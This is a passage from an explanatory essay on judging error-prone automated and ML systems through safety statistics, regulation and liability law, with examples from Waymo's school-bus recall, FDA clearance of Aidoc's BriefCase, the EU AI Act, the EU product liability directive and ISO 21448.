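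Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made the general case for this view in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared introducing automated cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of the futures they modelled, waiting led to more deaths. A regulator who takes a fleet off the road over a rare error may likewise cause more deaths than the error would.

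But total harm doesn't show how safe a system is around school buses, because a good average can hide a bad result in one situation, just as it can for a subgroup. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. If we treat the 25 violations that Reuters counted in Austin and Atlanta as independent trials, none of which led to a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per violation is 11%.

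Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but Waymo did not rely on that comparison alone. Its chief safety officer said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that high standards include "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose judging each crash individually, by asking whether an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have avoided the harm. If so, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence, as a human driver would be. The victim wouldn't have to find a flaw in the software, which would take expensive experts, and the manufacturer couldn't defend itself by showing that its other cars drove safely. Koopman and Widen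 accept total harm as a long-term measure of success, but they object that a fleet can reduce it and still shift risk onto vulnerable people, such as pedestrians.

Their proposal is compatible with the RAND argument, because a manufacturer can keep a beneficial fleet on the road and still compensate the people it negligently injures. But the proposal applies only after someone has suffered a loss. None of the 25 violations would have led to a claim, so a regulator still needs traffic law or a defect rule to act before a child is hurt.

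The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a standard of conduct with one based on rates. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim at a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The wording resembles the standard for careless driving, which is driving below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that standard to one manoeuvre. Under it, a driver is not excused because other people do the same, so the fact that five drivers passed the bus in Austin would be no defence.

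To receive authorisation, however, a vehicle has to travel with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. This requirement concerns the rate of infractions, but it sets no numerical limit. One infraction can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't show that the risk was unacceptable. The careful and competent driver is also hard to use as a statistical benchmark, because crash records include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and nobody keeps separate records for the careful ones. A company whose vehicles crash less often than the average human driver has therefore not yet shown that it meets the UK standard.

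### A bound that must clear a goal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often judges diagnostic software by an explicit statistical test. In its 2013 guidance on pivotal studies, the agency defines a *performance goal* as a numerical value that it considers sufficient for comparison with a study's result. The developer usually has to show that the lower confidence bound, not just the observed result, is above the goal.

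Aidoc's BriefCase program checks head CT scans for bleeding and alerts the radiologist to suspicious ones. The FDA cleared it in 2018. In the study behind the clearance, Aidoc ran the program on 198 scans from three hospitals and compared its results with those of expert readers. The goal was 80% for both *sensitivity*, the share of scans with bleeding that the program flags, and *specificity*, the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag.

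| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.6% | 86.6% to 97.6% | 80% |
| Specificity | 92.3% | 85.4% to 96.6% | 80% |

Both lower bounds are above 80%, so the program met the goal. The sensitivity corresponds to 88 of 94 scans with bleeding, which means that it missed six. By the exact method described earlier, it could have missed 11 and still passed:

Pr(at most 11 misses in 94, if the true sensitivity is 80%) = 2.47%

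This probability is just under the 2.5% that a two-sided 95% interval allows on each side. With 12 misses, the observed sensitivity would have been 87.2% and the probability 4.7%, and the program would have failed.

The FDA can accept a goal of 80% because BriefCase only changes the order in which a radiologist reads the scans. If it misses a bleed, the patient usually waits as long as they would have without the software. The same goal would be alarmingly low if nobody else looked at the scans.

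After clearance, single events matter again. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report an event if information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A program that stops sending alerts fits that definition, but it is less clear whether one missed bleed does, because a program with a stated sensitivity of 93.6% misses some bleeds even when it performs as specified. If the patient dies after the resulting delay, the manufacturer may have to report the event even though the program still meets its specification.

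### Declared accuracy and the injured person in the EU

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and to declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not set the thresholds, but they must suit the system's purpose. A single wrong output therefore does not contradict the declaration, unless the provider declared that the system would make no errors.

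A *serious incident* needs only one event. The Act uses the term for an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Once these duties apply, a provider will generally have to report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider can't wait for a statistically significant number of incidents. Reporting an incident doesn't amount to admitting that the system misses its declared accuracy, because a system that meets it exactly can still cause a death.

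Whether an injured person receives compensation depends on other rules. Directive 2024/2853 on product liability includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court therefore cannot decide whether a product is defective from the maker's error rate or the victim's personal hopes alone. It must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale and any recall.

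The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The victim doesn't have to show how many other bottles exploded. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

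For ML-based systems, much will depend on which errors courts find obvious. A car driving into a clearly visible wall probably qualifies, but a program missing a faint tumour probably doesn't, since a competent doctor might have missed it too. The manufacturer may also argue that users should have expected some misses because its instructions declared a sensitivity of 94%. This defence has limits, because the directive's recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The court can also presume a defect if the victim has shown that one is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

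Victims can also rely on failure counts. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers had an abnormally high risk of failure, a court could treat any pacemaker from that group as defective without proof that it had the flaw. Patients cannot be expected to wait for a device in their chest to fail. Like the American wheel case, the ruling uses a group's record to decide about each member, but it puts more weight on the severity of a failure.

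### Harm without a malfunction

Engineers long defined safety in terms of malfunctions, but a trained model can cause harm without one. Suppose an emergency-braking system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes hard on a motorway. The camera, the computer and the code may all have worked as designed. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards when they result from *functional insufficiencies*, which are weaknesses in the system's specification or capabilities. It also covers hazards from foreseeable misuse.

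The standard distinguishes an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk that is no longer unreasonable, from a *validation target*, the amount of evidence engineers need to argue that they have met the criterion. Suppose a manufacturer accepts at most one dangerous false braking in ten million kilometres. By the zero-failure formula, its validation target for 95% confidence would be about 30 million representative kilometres without such an event. If one occurred during the test, the manufacturer would miss this target, but that would not prove that the risk exceeds the criterion.

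ISO 21448 sets no universal number for the criterion. Manufacturers can derive one from accident statistics, from the risk of comparable systems or from a required improvement on human driving. Choosing between these methods raises the dispute over total harm again, because a criterion based on average crashes is easier to meet than one based on a careful driver.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors in an AI component's outputs. Developers have to derive measurable requirements for the component from the vehicle's safety requirements, and the document sets no common error rate for all components. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) applies the general software-testing standards of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI systems of every kind. Testers can use it to plan and document a test, but they have to take the permitted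 error rate from the product's requirements.

ETSI's report did not specify which individual deviations count as failures. Under these standards, the manufacturer must decide that when it sets the acceptance criterion, and a regulator or court may later disagree.
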